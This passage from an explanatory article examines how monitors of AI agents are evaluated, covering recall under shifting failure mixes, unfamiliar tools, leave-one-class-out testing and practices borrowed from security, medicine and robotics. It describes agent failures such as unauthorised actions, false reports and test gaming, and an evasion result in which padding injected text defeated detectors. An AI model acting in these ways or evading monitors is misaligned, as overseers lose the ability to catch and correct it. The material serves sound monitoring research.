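| A new failure class appears | Unknown for the new class, same for the others | Same | Depends on recall for the new class |

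A company can calculate the first two effects from test results it already has, but the other two require new data. The shifts tend to occur together, since a new tool creates both unfamiliar normal sessions and new ways to fail.

### A new mix of failures

Overall recall is a weighted average:

overall recall = sum over all combinations of classes of (share of failures × recall)

Only the mix of failures changes in the table below. The invented company's monitor always catches the same share of each combination, and there are always 400 failures in 100,000 sessions.

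| Failure classes in the session | Recall | Original mix | More rigged tests | More unauthorised actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A only (unauthorised action) | 80% | 150 | 40 | 280 |
| B only (false report) | 40% | 100 | 150 | 40 |
| C only (gaming a test) | 20% | 50 | 120 | 10 |
| A and B | 90% | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| B and C | 50% | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| **Overall recall** | | **61%** | **42%** | **75%** |
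| **Precision** | | **19.7%** | **14.5%** | **23.2%** |

The fall in recall from 61% to 42% could mislead a manager into thinking the monitor had broken. Recall for a single class can also mislead. The monitor catches false reports more easily when they occur alongside an unauthorised action, so its recall for false reports varies with the mix, from 57% in the original to 47% in the second and 68% in the third. If the company has recall for every combination of failures, it can calculate recall for any mix, although the rarer combinations will have wide intervals.

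A new mix of failures can also change which monitor is best. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, choosing the best single probe for all types of deception raised AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound because it relies on choosing probes by their test results.

### New tools

Abbasi and colleagues measured how detectors of hijacked agents cope with unfamiliar tools. They define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test set whose tool also appeared in the training data. New tasks with familiar tools caused no detectable change in AUROC, and neither did new users and companies. The researchers then hid a growing share of the 103 tool names at test time:

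| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positive rate, all known | False positive rate, none known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression on behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Recurrent network on tool sequence and behaviour | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

Hiding the tool names completely reverses the ranking of the three detectors. The behaviour-only detector is unaffected because it uses features such as session length and the number of different tools. The order changes near 50% coverage. At 48%, the detector with tool counts had already fallen slightly behind the one without them (0.825 against 0.830). If a company replaced half its tools, the detector that won its original comparison might therefore no longer be the best choice.

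The cause is mostly inputs that did not occur in training. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum, called the logit, and converts it to a score from 0 to 1. A session that uses only new tools has a count of zero for every known tool, and these zeros add the same constant to the logit of every such session. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain, such as email or banking, with all its tools, the constant was between 1.65 and 1.90. This multiplies the predicted odds of hijacking by five to seven, whether or not anyone hijacked the session.

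The constant is the same for all these sessions, so only the behavioural features can affect their ranking. But training fitted the weights of those features alongside the tool counts, and on their own those weights ranked sessions worse than the weights of the behaviour-only detector.

The recurrent network has a similar problem. It represents every unfamiliar tool with one "unknown" code that appeared in no training session, so the network never learned how to handle it. Its logits were 6.5 higher on average for normal sessions from the held-out domains than for normal training sessions.

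A simple remedy is to randomly replace one in five tool names with the "unknown" code during training, a form of dropout. The network's AUROC then stayed at 0.943 on familiar tools and fell only to 0.794 when every tool was new, while its false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. It still ranked sessions worse than the behaviour-only detector when every tool was new.

The reversal may be less pronounced elsewhere. AgentDrift, the benchmark used here, is an extreme case because its five domains share no tools. When the researchers held out one group of tasks at a time in recorded AgentDojo runs, the ranking of the two logistic regressions did not consistently reverse.

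A single feature can also make a detector perform worse on a new agent. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on an agent's messages and on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. They tested the detectors on 592 sessions of a different agent, with a different model and control program. Three of the four detectors kept an AUROC above 0.84, but the fourth fell to 0.66, with a wide margin of error. They traced the drop to a feature that counted files in the temporary folder. The original control program wrote files there in every session, while the new one often kept everything in memory, so the count was zero in 57% of its sessions.

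### A second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where only 7.5% of the tool calls used a tool that appeared in the training data. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on different user tasks from AgentDojo.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested within AgentDojo |
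|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the session | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.930 (no training) | – |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.934 (no training) | – |

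None of the trained detectors did better than chance on the new benchmark, including two that were nearly perfect on the old one.

The last column is a within-target control, needed to interpret an AUROC near 0.5 in the column before it. Such a score can mean that the detector learned the wrong thing from AgentDrift, or that its features carry little information about hijacking in AgentDojo. The researchers attributed a low score to the transfer only if the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.80 within AgentDojo. The recurrent network, the step-embedding detector and the word-based detector met this threshold. The behaviour-only detector didn't, so its features are probably weak on AgentDojo. The detector with tool counts missed the threshold by 0.003, so its verdict depends on the exact cut-off.

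The word-based detector is a content baseline that tests whether wording alone separates the classes. On AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions, 5% of attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and no benign runs, so a rule that looked for them had an AUROC of 0.998. A detector can evidently score very well on either benchmark by recognising traces of how the data was produced. People can also manipulate surface cues, so a monitor that depends on them may fail even if the benchmark stays the same.

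AlignmentCheck judges whether each action serves the user's request. That may be closer to what hijacking is, but the experiment can't prove that this is why it transferred. Meta had evaluated the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo, so the 0.930 may be optimistic. At a 2% attack rate, most alarms with the Llama model would still be false.

The experiment also does not show which difference between the benchmarks made the trained detectors fail, because the tools, the tasks, the attacks and the meaning of the labels all changed at once.

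### Why ranking and thresholds fail separately

Suppose a new tool adds 2 to the detector's logit for every session. The sessions stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but many normal sessions now exceed the old threshold. The company can fix this by raising the threshold. If the new tool instead scrambles the order, changing the threshold won't restore it.

The step-embedding detector comes close to the first case. In the held-out AgentDrift domains, it kept an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.959. But at its original threshold, the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three domains, and recall fell to 62% and 34.5% in the other two. The detector had no untrained input for unknown tools, so the fix for that problem would not have prevented these changes.

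The detector with tool counts showed the opposite pattern when moved to AgentDojo. It flagged 22.5% of hijacked runs, down from 77.1% on AgentDrift, while the share of benign runs it flagged rose only slightly, from 19.2% to 22.4%. A company that monitored only false alarms would have noticed little change.

Even a monitor without task-specific training can have an unstable false positive rate. AlignmentCheck with Claude flagged 31.3% of negatives on AgentDrift and 3.8% on AgentDojo, with the same prompt and decision rule.

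Gao's thresholds were meant to keep false alarms to at most 10%, but on AgentDojo they gave 18.7% to 20.0%. The calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark and involved the same agent and type of attack, but different user tasks. The monitor that used only visible information also exceeded the limit, so the problem was not limited to monitors that use activations. In the refusal setting, the combined monitor stayed within the 10% limit, with 9.1% false alarms.

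Gao recommends checking separately whether there are enough normal cases to set a threshold, whether failures score above it, and whether it keeps its false alarm rate on new cases. AUROC doesn't measure any of these. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC for their probes because they say monitoring depends on ranking and no threshold is comparable between familiar and new data. They are right about thresholds, but that is a reason to test them on new data, since a company needs a threshold to raise alarms.

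Teams can often reset a detector's threshold on local data without labels. This can restore the number of alarms that staff expect, but not a detector's lost ability to rank attacks above normal sessions. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain and set the threshold to reproduce the original alarm rate. For the detector with tool counts, this reduced the false positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. But when they repeated this for a 2% attack rate, the recurrent network caught only 12–27% of the attacks.

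### Prompts from a new source

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how much the results of malicious-prompt detectors depend on training and testing with data from the same sources. The study used 18 public datasets, containing about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained probes on the activations of four models. Ordinary cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so each dataset appears in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all datasets except one and tests it on that one.

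| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave one dataset out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe can therefore classify their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset, and a separate classifier identified the dataset from the same kind of activations 89% of the time. However, a related type of probe had almost the same AUROC after the removal of 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts, so Fomin doesn't claim that those shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers generalise also failed to close the gap.

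Part of the gap may come from probes using different score scales, not from poor ranking. The lower AUROC is calculated by pooling scores from separate probes, one for each held-out dataset. If one probe gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each ranks its own prompts well. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, so the scales seem to differ. Different scales can't explain the whole gap, because AUROC still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 within single datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

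Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on data from other sources:

| Behaviour | New test data | Best AUROC on familiar data | Best AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Deception | AI Liar: same answers, different instructions | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Deception | Roleplaying: same scenario, different answers | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| High-stakes requests | Real conversations with several turns | 0.996 | 0.774 |
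| Sycophancy | Arithmetic instead of general facts | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The honest and deceptive examples in the deception training data contain the same assistant text and differ only in the system prompt. AI Liar has the same structure and Roleplaying doesn't, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. The training data for high-stakes requests consisted of single synthetic messages. The best probe varies from row to row, so a company that had to choose one in advance would probably do slightly worse.

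Activations may still contain the necessary information despite these drops. Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.964 on Roleplaying. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested probes trained on Roleplaying on three other deception datasets and compared them with probes trained on those datasets. The latter used only the 100 main directions of variation in the Roleplaying activations, but could still separate honest from deceptive answers on every dataset. The difficulty is finding the right direction without labels from the new data.

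More varied training data may help. *Telling FIBS* used what it describes as the most diverse set of falsehoods so far. It reports that probes were highly effective at detecting when models lied about a hidden goal, a case where earlier work had found probes ineffective.

### Testing on an unseen failure class

A new dataset may still contain familiar kinds of failure. To estimate how a monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind, evaluators can pretend that one class hasn't been discovered yet. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) sets out this procedure for network intrusions. Applied to AI failures, leave-one-class-out testing works as follows:

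1. Remove one failure class from the training data.
2. Train the monitor on the normal cases and the remaining classes.
3. Set the threshold on separate normal cases.
4. Measure recall on the removed class.
5. Repeat for each class.

The third step keeps the comparison fair. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which tests network intrusion detectors on six families of attack, resets the threshold after each retraining and compares detection at a false positive rate of 1%. Without this step, a monitor can appear to generalise worse or better only because it raises alarms more or less readily, as happened in the fine-tuning experiment by Yang and colleagues.

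King and colleagues tested agent monitors this way, with attacks sorted into seven groups. For each group, they also held out normal sessions from the same tool servers so the detectors couldn't benefit from having seen them. The best detector, a fine-tuned Llama model that read only system calls, had an average AUROC of 0.922 on the held-out groups, and several simpler detectors reached about 0.85. These results are encouraging, but AUROC measures ranking and doesn't show how many attacks a detector would catch at a fixed threshold.

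The procedure makes less sense for a prompted LLM. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, removed all examples of one category from an LLM judge's prompt, and the judge's score for early intervention fell by only 0.02 on average. But an LLM's training data probably already covers supply chain attacks, so removing a few examples from the prompt doesn't make those attacks unfamiliar. The small drop shows that the judge hardly needs the examples, but it is little evidence of how well the judge would detect a kind of failure that nobody has described yet.

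*Zero Day Attacks* (2026) argues that many systems said to detect previously unknown attacks really detect anomalous behaviour. The distinction matters to a company if unusual but harmless work triggers the same alarm. Tests should therefore include normal sessions that are unlike anything in the training data.

### How overlap spoils the test

Leave-one-class-out testing assumes that removing a class removes everything that could teach the monitor about it. When classes overlap, this is often false.

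Suppose the company wants to know whether its monitor would catch false reports (class B) if it had never seen one. It trains on last month's sessions, which had the same mix of failures, and tests on the current 400 failures. An engineer removes last month's sessions with only a false report but keeps those that also belong to class A or C. The retrained monitor then catches:

| Sessions with a false report | Total | Caught |
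|---|---:|---:|
| B only | 100 | 25 |
| A and B | 60 | 54 |
| B and C | 40 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 99 |

The engineer reports 49.5% recall on an unseen failure, but half the test sessions also contain a familiar failure, which may have triggered the alarm. On the other half, recall is only 25%. Even 25% is too high, because the training data still contained false reports in the sessions with two classes. Suppose the engineer removes these too and retrains, and the monitor then catches 15 of the 100 sessions with only a false report. That is less than a third of the recall first reported. These figures are invented, but the same two leaks can occur whenever a session can belong to several classes.

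Classes that never occur together can still resemble each other. Fomin's data include two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with similar activations. Probes classified 71.1% of harmful requests correctly when Fomin held out one set at a time from training, but 44.6% when both were held out together. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in other text, the same change shifted the result by one point or less. Some of the drop for harmful requests could be a threshold failure, but it suggests that training on one set had made the other much easier to classify.

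The AgentDojo control used by Abbasi and colleagues has a similar weakness. Its training and test sets had different user tasks but could include attacks with the same goal. When the team separated the attacks by goal instead, the AUROCs of the three detectors that don't read the text fell from 0.741–0.840 to 0.645–0.719.

Some overlap may also remain in the test by King and colleagues. They grouped attacks using categories published by OWASP, a security organisation, and put three kinds of attack based on prompt injection in one group. But they also link command injection and multi-stage persistence, which are in other groups, to prompt injection. These two attacks stay in the training data when the prompt injection group is held out. It is unclear how much this affects the results, since attacks in the same broad category can leave very different traces.

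### A cleaner split and its costs

A stricter split for false reports would work like this:

1. Remove every session with a false report from the training data, whatever other classes it has.
2. Also remove sessions that only some annotators marked as false reports. Otherwise the monitor may learn from them, or learn to treat them as normal.
3. Remove close relatives, such as runs of the same task or cases generated from the same template, using rules written before anyone sees the results.
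4. Test on sessions that contain only a false report, and report the sessions with several classes separately.
5. Train a comparison monitor on the same number of failures drawn from all classes, to check whether a drop comes from the missing class or just from having less data.

The third step should not use the monitor's own scores to decide which sessions are similar, because that would remove the cases the monitor detects easily and make its recall look worse than it is.

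The first and fourth steps alone are expensive for the company:

| Class held out | Failures removed from training | Failures left for training | Failures left for the clean test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, unauthorised action | 210 | 190 | 150 |
| B, false report | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| C, gaming a test | 90 | 310 | 50 |

With 15 of 100 sessions caught, the 95% interval for recall is 9% to 23%. The company also has to train a separate monitor for each class, plus the comparison monitors.

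Removing similar cases can shrink the training set even further. An agent that rigs a test and then announces that all tests pass has made a true but misleading statement. Annotators might not call it a false report, but training on it could still help the monitor learn to recognise false reports. If the company removed all test gaming for this reason, only the 150 sessions whose sole failure was an unauthorised action would be left for training, and the evaluation would measure a monitor that the company would never use.

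Removing test examples that also appear in the training data sometimes changes the results very little. In Gao's refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests (about a fifth) also appeared in the official training set. Without them, the combined monitor's recall at the 5% budget fell from 71.9% to 70.7%, and its AUROC rose slightly. Gao could therefore rule out repeated requests as the reason for the monitor's performance.

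The strict test may also be too pessimistic, since many new failures will be variations on old ones or occur alongside them. *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry* (2022) holds out two kinds of network attack, those that differ in tactics and technique from everything in the training data and those that are new members of a familiar family. The company could likewise report recall separately for entirely new failures, new variants, and new failures that occur together with a known one. Detections in the last group are still useful, because a reviewer who opens the session because of the unauthorised action may also find the false report.

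## Which practices from other detection fields carry over?

Leave-one-class-out testing and Axelsson's warning about rare events both came to AI monitoring from research on network intrusions. Security, medicine, industrial monitoring and robotics have other practices worth borrowing. Each practice depends on assumptions about how cases arise and who labels them, and only some of these assumptions hold for AI monitoring.

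### Computer security

Most machine learning assumes a closed world, in which the training data includes every kind of case the classifier will encounter in use. According to Abbasi and colleagues' summary, Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) says this assumption does not hold for anomaly-based intrusion detection. It does not hold for AI agents either, because a company can connect a new tool overnight. This is another reason to include unfamiliar but harmless work in the test.

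*TESSERACT* (2019) showed that biased splits between training and test data inflate the results of malware classifiers. A common safeguard is to split the data by time, training the detector on earlier cases and testing it on later ones. A random split can put samples of a new malware family in both the training and test sets, so the detector learns from cases it could not yet have seen.

Time-ordered splits work if the later data includes the changes that matter. Many changes to an AI agent happen on particular days, when a developer updates its model, instructions or tools. A company could train its monitor and set the threshold on sessions from before an update, then test on sessions from after it. Synthetic benchmarks have no meaningful dates, so their users have to split the data by task or tool instead.

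The right way to separate training and test data depends on what the detector uses. Abbasi and colleagues cite *MCPShield*, a study in which a detector based on tool-call metadata had an AUROC of 0.898 with a random split but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. Abbasi and colleagues' own detectors still performed well on new tasks because those tasks used tools that were in the training data.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) lists common pitfalls, including biased samples and spurious correlations. Evaluations of agent monitors have similar gaps. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven of these evaluations. Three did not test any change in conditions, six had no test on a second benchmark or comparable control, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector.

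An experiment by the same team suggests that adaptive attackers matter. Their simple detectors relied partly on the length of tool outputs, which tended to be shorter in hijacked sessions. An attacker who plants text in a tool output can make it longer. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text had this effect on recall:

| Detector | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour | 77.1% | 3.3% |
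| Recurrent network | 68.2% | 0% |
| Step embeddings | 79.6% | 53.1% |

This shows that a monitor can depend on something an attacker controls. It doesn't prove that attackers could evade the detectors, because the team did not check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent. On AgentDojo, where the relationship with length was reversed, padding slightly raised the logistic regression's recall.

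### Medicine

Besides verification bias, which also affects companies that read only flagged sessions, medical researchers worry about spectrum bias. A diagnostic test can look excellent in a study that compares severely ill patients with healthy volunteers. It may do much worse in a clinic, where some patients have early disease and others have a different illness with similar symptoms. To avoid this, researchers often spend a set period enrolling every patient whom doctors suspect of having the disease.

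The equivalent for a monitor is to test it on all sessions from a chosen week, instead of comparing blatant failures with routine work. This sample would contain plenty of normal sessions, with hard negatives in their natural proportion. It would rarely contain enough failures, so a company could plant some, grade them by subtlety, and report recall for each grade.

A medical study also needs a reference test, such as a biopsy, and that test can be wrong. Reviewers' labels serve as the reference for a monitor, and the effect of their errors on its measured recall depends on whether the monitor makes the same mistakes. Suppose reviewers label all 100,000 of the company's sessions. They recognise 360 of the 400 failures and wrongly mark 100 normal sessions as failures, so they label 460 sessions as failures.

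| Reviewers' mistakes | Labelled failures | With an alarm | Measured recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated to the monitor's | 460 | 221 | 48% |
| On sessions the monitor also gets wrong | 460 | 344 | 75% |

The monitor's true recall is 61% in both rows. Related mistakes are more dangerous for a company because they make the monitor look better than it is.

When no reference test is good enough, medical researchers sometimes give patients several imperfect tests and use a statistical model to estimate all their error rates together. The simplest models assume that the tests make independent mistakes among patients with the same true condition. That assumption is doubtful when one LLM provides the labels and another is the monitor.

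Reporting standards need the least adaptation. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers the information readers need to judge a result, and an extension, STARD-AI, covers tests that use AI. Several items have close equivalents for monitors:

| A diagnostic study reports | An evaluation of a monitor could report |
|---|---|
| How researchers selected patients | How the evaluator sampled sessions, and from which model version |
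| The reference test and the reason for choosing it | Who or what assigned the labels, and the rule for disputes |
| Whether people reading one test knew the result of the other | Whether the annotators could see the alarms |
| Whether researchers set the threshold in advance | The same, with the data used to set it |
| Inconclusive and missing results | Sessions the monitor could not score |
| How many patients left the study at each stage | How many sessions each filter removed |

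The last two items can noticeably affect results. When Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with Claude on AgentDojo, the model refused to answer 174 times, and the monitor's default rule counted each refusal as a flag. Excluding the refusals reduced the false positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. The team also removed runs with fewer than two tool calls, which were 236 of 628 benign runs (38%) but only 70 of 2,364 hijacked ones (3%). They report both the refusals and the removals, so readers can account for them. A checklist makes such choices harder to overlook, though it doesn't guarantee that a study is sound.

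### Time-series anomaly detection

Sensors in factories and data centres produce a reading at every time step, and an anomaly can last for thousands of steps. Many studies score detectors with point adjustment, which counts every step of an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The rationale is that one alert is enough for an operator to act.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores can do extremely well under this rule. Suppose a detector flags each step at random with probability q, and an anomaly lasts L steps. Without adjustment, recall is just q. With adjustment, it is the chance of at least one flag in the stretch:

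adjusted recall = 1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

The false positive rate is still q, because the adjustment changes only anomalous steps. If 5% of all steps are anomalous and the detector flags 1% of steps at random, the results are:

| Length of each anomaly | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any length, no adjustment | 1% | 5% | 0.02 |
| 10 steps, adjusted | 10% | 33% | 0.15 |
| 100 steps, adjusted | 63% | 77% | 0.70 |
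| 500 steps, adjusted | 99% | 84% | 0.91 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). Under point adjustment, a detector that flags any step of an anomaly is credited with detecting every step of it. Anomalies in the standard benchmarks generally last 100 to 5,000 steps, so a detector that assigns random scores can approach a perfect F1 after adjustment. On WADI, a dataset from a model water network, Kim and colleagues found that existing methods did no better than random scores after adjustment.

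The same mistake is possible with AI agents, since one alarm anywhere in a bad session often counts as a detection. The random detector scores well because the evaluator counts detections per anomalous stretch but false alarms per step. Counting both per session removes most of this advantage. In sessions of 500 steps, the random detector would flag 99% of the bad sessions and also 99% of the normal ones.

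Random flags still catch a larger share of failed sessions than of normal ones if failed sessions are longer. With 200 steps in a failed session and 100 in a normal one, they would flag 87% of failed sessions and 63% of normal ones. This can happen in practice: in the AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used, length alone separated hijacked from benign runs with an AUROC of 0.675. An evaluation should therefore include a random score and a length-only score as baselines.

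Kim and colleagues also suggest an untrained neural network as a baseline. The anomaly score is the difference between the network's input and output. Because the output is close to zero, the score is roughly the size of the input, which is enough to detect sudden spikes. When evaluated without point adjustment, this baseline performed about as well as published methods.

PA%K, an alternative to point adjustment, credits a whole anomalous stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of it. This suits failures that last, such as an agent stuck in a loop, but is a poor fit for an unauthorised payment, which may take one step. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a variant that counts an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes within its first k steps, which is more useful when a late alarm can't prevent harm.

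Replacing the measure does not remove the problem if researchers can choose their best result. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, gave random detectors several attempts and reported the best one. A single random run did not score well on affiliation-F1, which rewards alarms close to an anomaly, but the best of three runs reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at least a quarter of the series. For measures based on ROC curves, this took about nine to eleven runs. Scores on PA%K and on measures based on precision and recall barely changed in most of the tests. Anyone who tries many prompts for an LLM monitor on the same test set has a similar advantage, so the number of prompts tried belongs in the results.

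A fair measure is little use with a bad benchmark. Wu and Keogh (2021), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, describe four flaws: trivial problems, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and run-to-failure bias, where anomalies tend to occur near the end of a recording. They solved 316 of the 367 series in a popular Yahoo benchmark (86.1%), each with a single line of code. For 193 series, flagging any sudden change above a certain size was enough. They tuned the settings separately for each series, so one rule with settings fixed in advance would probably do worse. The result still shows that most of these series can't be used to demonstrate the value of a complex detector.

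Testing whether a simple rule can solve a benchmark carries over well to AI systems. AgentDojo fails a version of this test, since a search for five fixed phrases identifies hijacked runs almost perfectly. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders vary the wording of attacks and generate hard negatives from the same templates as the attacks. Builders could also check for run-to-failure bias, where failures cluster near the end of a run, by testing a rule that always points to the last step.

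Wu and Keogh would prefer each test series to contain exactly one anomaly and the detector to return only the most likely location. The score is then the share of series in which that location is correct. For AI agents, this would test whether a monitor can find the bad step in a run known to contain one. It would not measure false alarms, which Wu and Keogh say evaluators should assess separately, and it would not suit sessions with several failures.

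The history of time-series anomaly detection is a reason for caution about rankings of AI monitors. The field has many methods, but *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear which perform best, mainly because of flawed evaluation.

### Robotics

A robot monitor has to raise an alarm before the robot drops or breaks something, so researchers measure when the alarm comes. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) trains a monitor on the activations of a robot's control model. The paper defines detection time as the first moment the monitor's score exceeds the threshold, and averages this time over the failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm.

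Mean detection time can mislead because it leaves out failures the monitor missed. Suppose one monitor catches two of ten failures, both at step 5. Another catches the same two at step 5 and six more at step 20. Their means are 5 and 16.25 steps, so the monitor that catches four times as many failures looks slower. A simple solution is to report recall at a series of deadlines, counting missed failures in the total each time.

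Detection time is also measured from the start of the run rather than from the first sign of trouble. A monitor that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run would have a perfect detection time, so detection time should be reported with the false positive rate. For agents, it helps to measure the time between the alarm and the harm. If an agent deletes a folder in one action, a monitor can prevent the deletion only by judging the action before it runs. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for robots by predicting the risk a proposed movement would create.

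An early alarm is useful only if someone can do something helpful in response. *RESCUE* (2026) restores a robot to saved states, tests interventions from there, and compares the costs of completing the task. An evaluator could do the same with a software agent by saving its environment when the alarm is raised, then continuing the run once with an intervention and once without. Restoring a software environment may be easier than restoring a physical scene, but an email or payment that has left the test environment can't be undone.

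Thresholds are as much of a problem for robots as for agents. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents a detector that tracks object positions and learns only from successful demonstrations. The paper measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and is about zero for random guesses. On one of the two benchmarks, the detector's MCC was 0.751 with the best possible threshold and 0.675 with thresholds calibrated on successful runs. The ranking also changed, with a different competing method strongest in each case.

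Rolland and colleagues also report that the observed alarm rates didn't match the calibration settings. At a nominal level of 5%, 0.2% to 3% of normal steps were flagged, and at 99%, 10% to 15% were. But the calibration targets the share of normal runs with a false alarm, while the observed rates are shares of steps. If 99% of normal runs each had false alarms on a tenth of their steps, about 10% of steps would be flagged. So the mismatch may come partly from comparing runs with steps, though the thresholds were also only approximate.

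Robot evaluations usually have a clear outcome, such as whether a cup ends up in the right place. But Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a robot can seem competent at every step while an early mistake leads to a much later failure. Many agent failures don't have a clear outcome to check. For example, an agent can make a false report while leaving the task and its environment as they should be, so a test of the final state won't reveal the false report.

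### When classes overlap and failures are rare

General classification research helps explain why monitors struggle when failures are both rare and hard to distinguish. In *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance*, Denil and Trappenberg (2011) varied both conditions in simulated data. The points lay in a square divided into four strips that alternated between two classes. Increasing the overlap blurred the borders until both classes covered the whole square. They also varied the larger class's share of the points from 50% to 95%.

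The experiment concerns score overlap, not label overlap. Each point had one correct class, but points from different classes could have the same features.

Researchers trained support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes, on 25 to 6,400 points and measured F1 for the smaller class. With enough training data, imbalance alone had little effect. Overlap alone lowered F1 steadily, about as much as it would for the best possible classifier. The researchers then predicted performance under both conditions together by assuming that the separate effects add up. With large training sets, performance was much worse than predicted, and it dropped suddenly at an overlap of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 78% of points in the larger class. Beyond this point, more training data did not help.

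Some of this interaction may come from F1 itself, which depends on prevalence. A classifier with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.80 when the classes are equally common, but only 0.64 when the smaller class makes up 22% of the cases. If the classes didn't overlap, the classifier would have an F1 of 1 at both class ratios. Adding the separate effects of imbalance and overlap would therefore give the wrong prediction even if training worked perfectly.

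Denil and Trappenberg propose a different explanation, which they call covert overfitting. In an ambiguous region, the classifier fits an intricate boundary to accidents of the training data. Many boundaries do equally well there, so testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem. They found that the trained classifiers were far more complex than necessary. Both explanations could be true.

Their exact breaking point means little for AI monitors, since it comes from one type of classifier on two-dimensional data, and failures are usually much rarer than 22%. But a monitor whose features can't distinguish false reports from honest ones may not improve with more labelled failures, and may instead need different information, such as the tool's actual output.

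Pascual-Triana, Charte and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance*, also describe class overlap and imbalance as mild problems on their own that make each other worse when combined, citing earlier work. They developed ways to measure overlap before training a classifier. One approach covers the data with balls that each contain points from only one class, then counts the balls. Classes that are mixed together need many small ones. A developer could apply this to a monitor's activations, but would have to adapt it for sessions with two failure classes because the standard version assigns each point a single class.

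Ortigosa-Hernández, Inza and Lozano (2016), in *Towards Competitive Classifiers for Unbalanced Classification Problems*, studied imbalance without overlap or other difficulties to see how class sizes alone affect performance measures. They recommend unweighted averages of the recall for each class, including geometric and harmonic means, which penalise low recall on any one class more than the arithmetic mean (the macro average) does. For the invented company's three classes, the geometric mean is 54.0% and the harmonic mean 50.3%, compared with a macro average of 57.7%. Like any measure of recall, these averages have to be reported with a false positive rate.

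### Where the comparison with other fields breaks down

A laboratory can evaluate a blood test once and use it for years, but AI developers may replace the monitored model, the monitor or both within months. King and colleagues found that most of their detectors still worked on a different agent, but one lost much of its accuracy. Changing the model that runs the monitor can also affect its precision. On AgentDojo, Llama and Claude versions of AlignmentCheck with the same prompt ranked runs almost equally well. At a 2% attack rate, however, Abbasi and colleagues estimated a precision of 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

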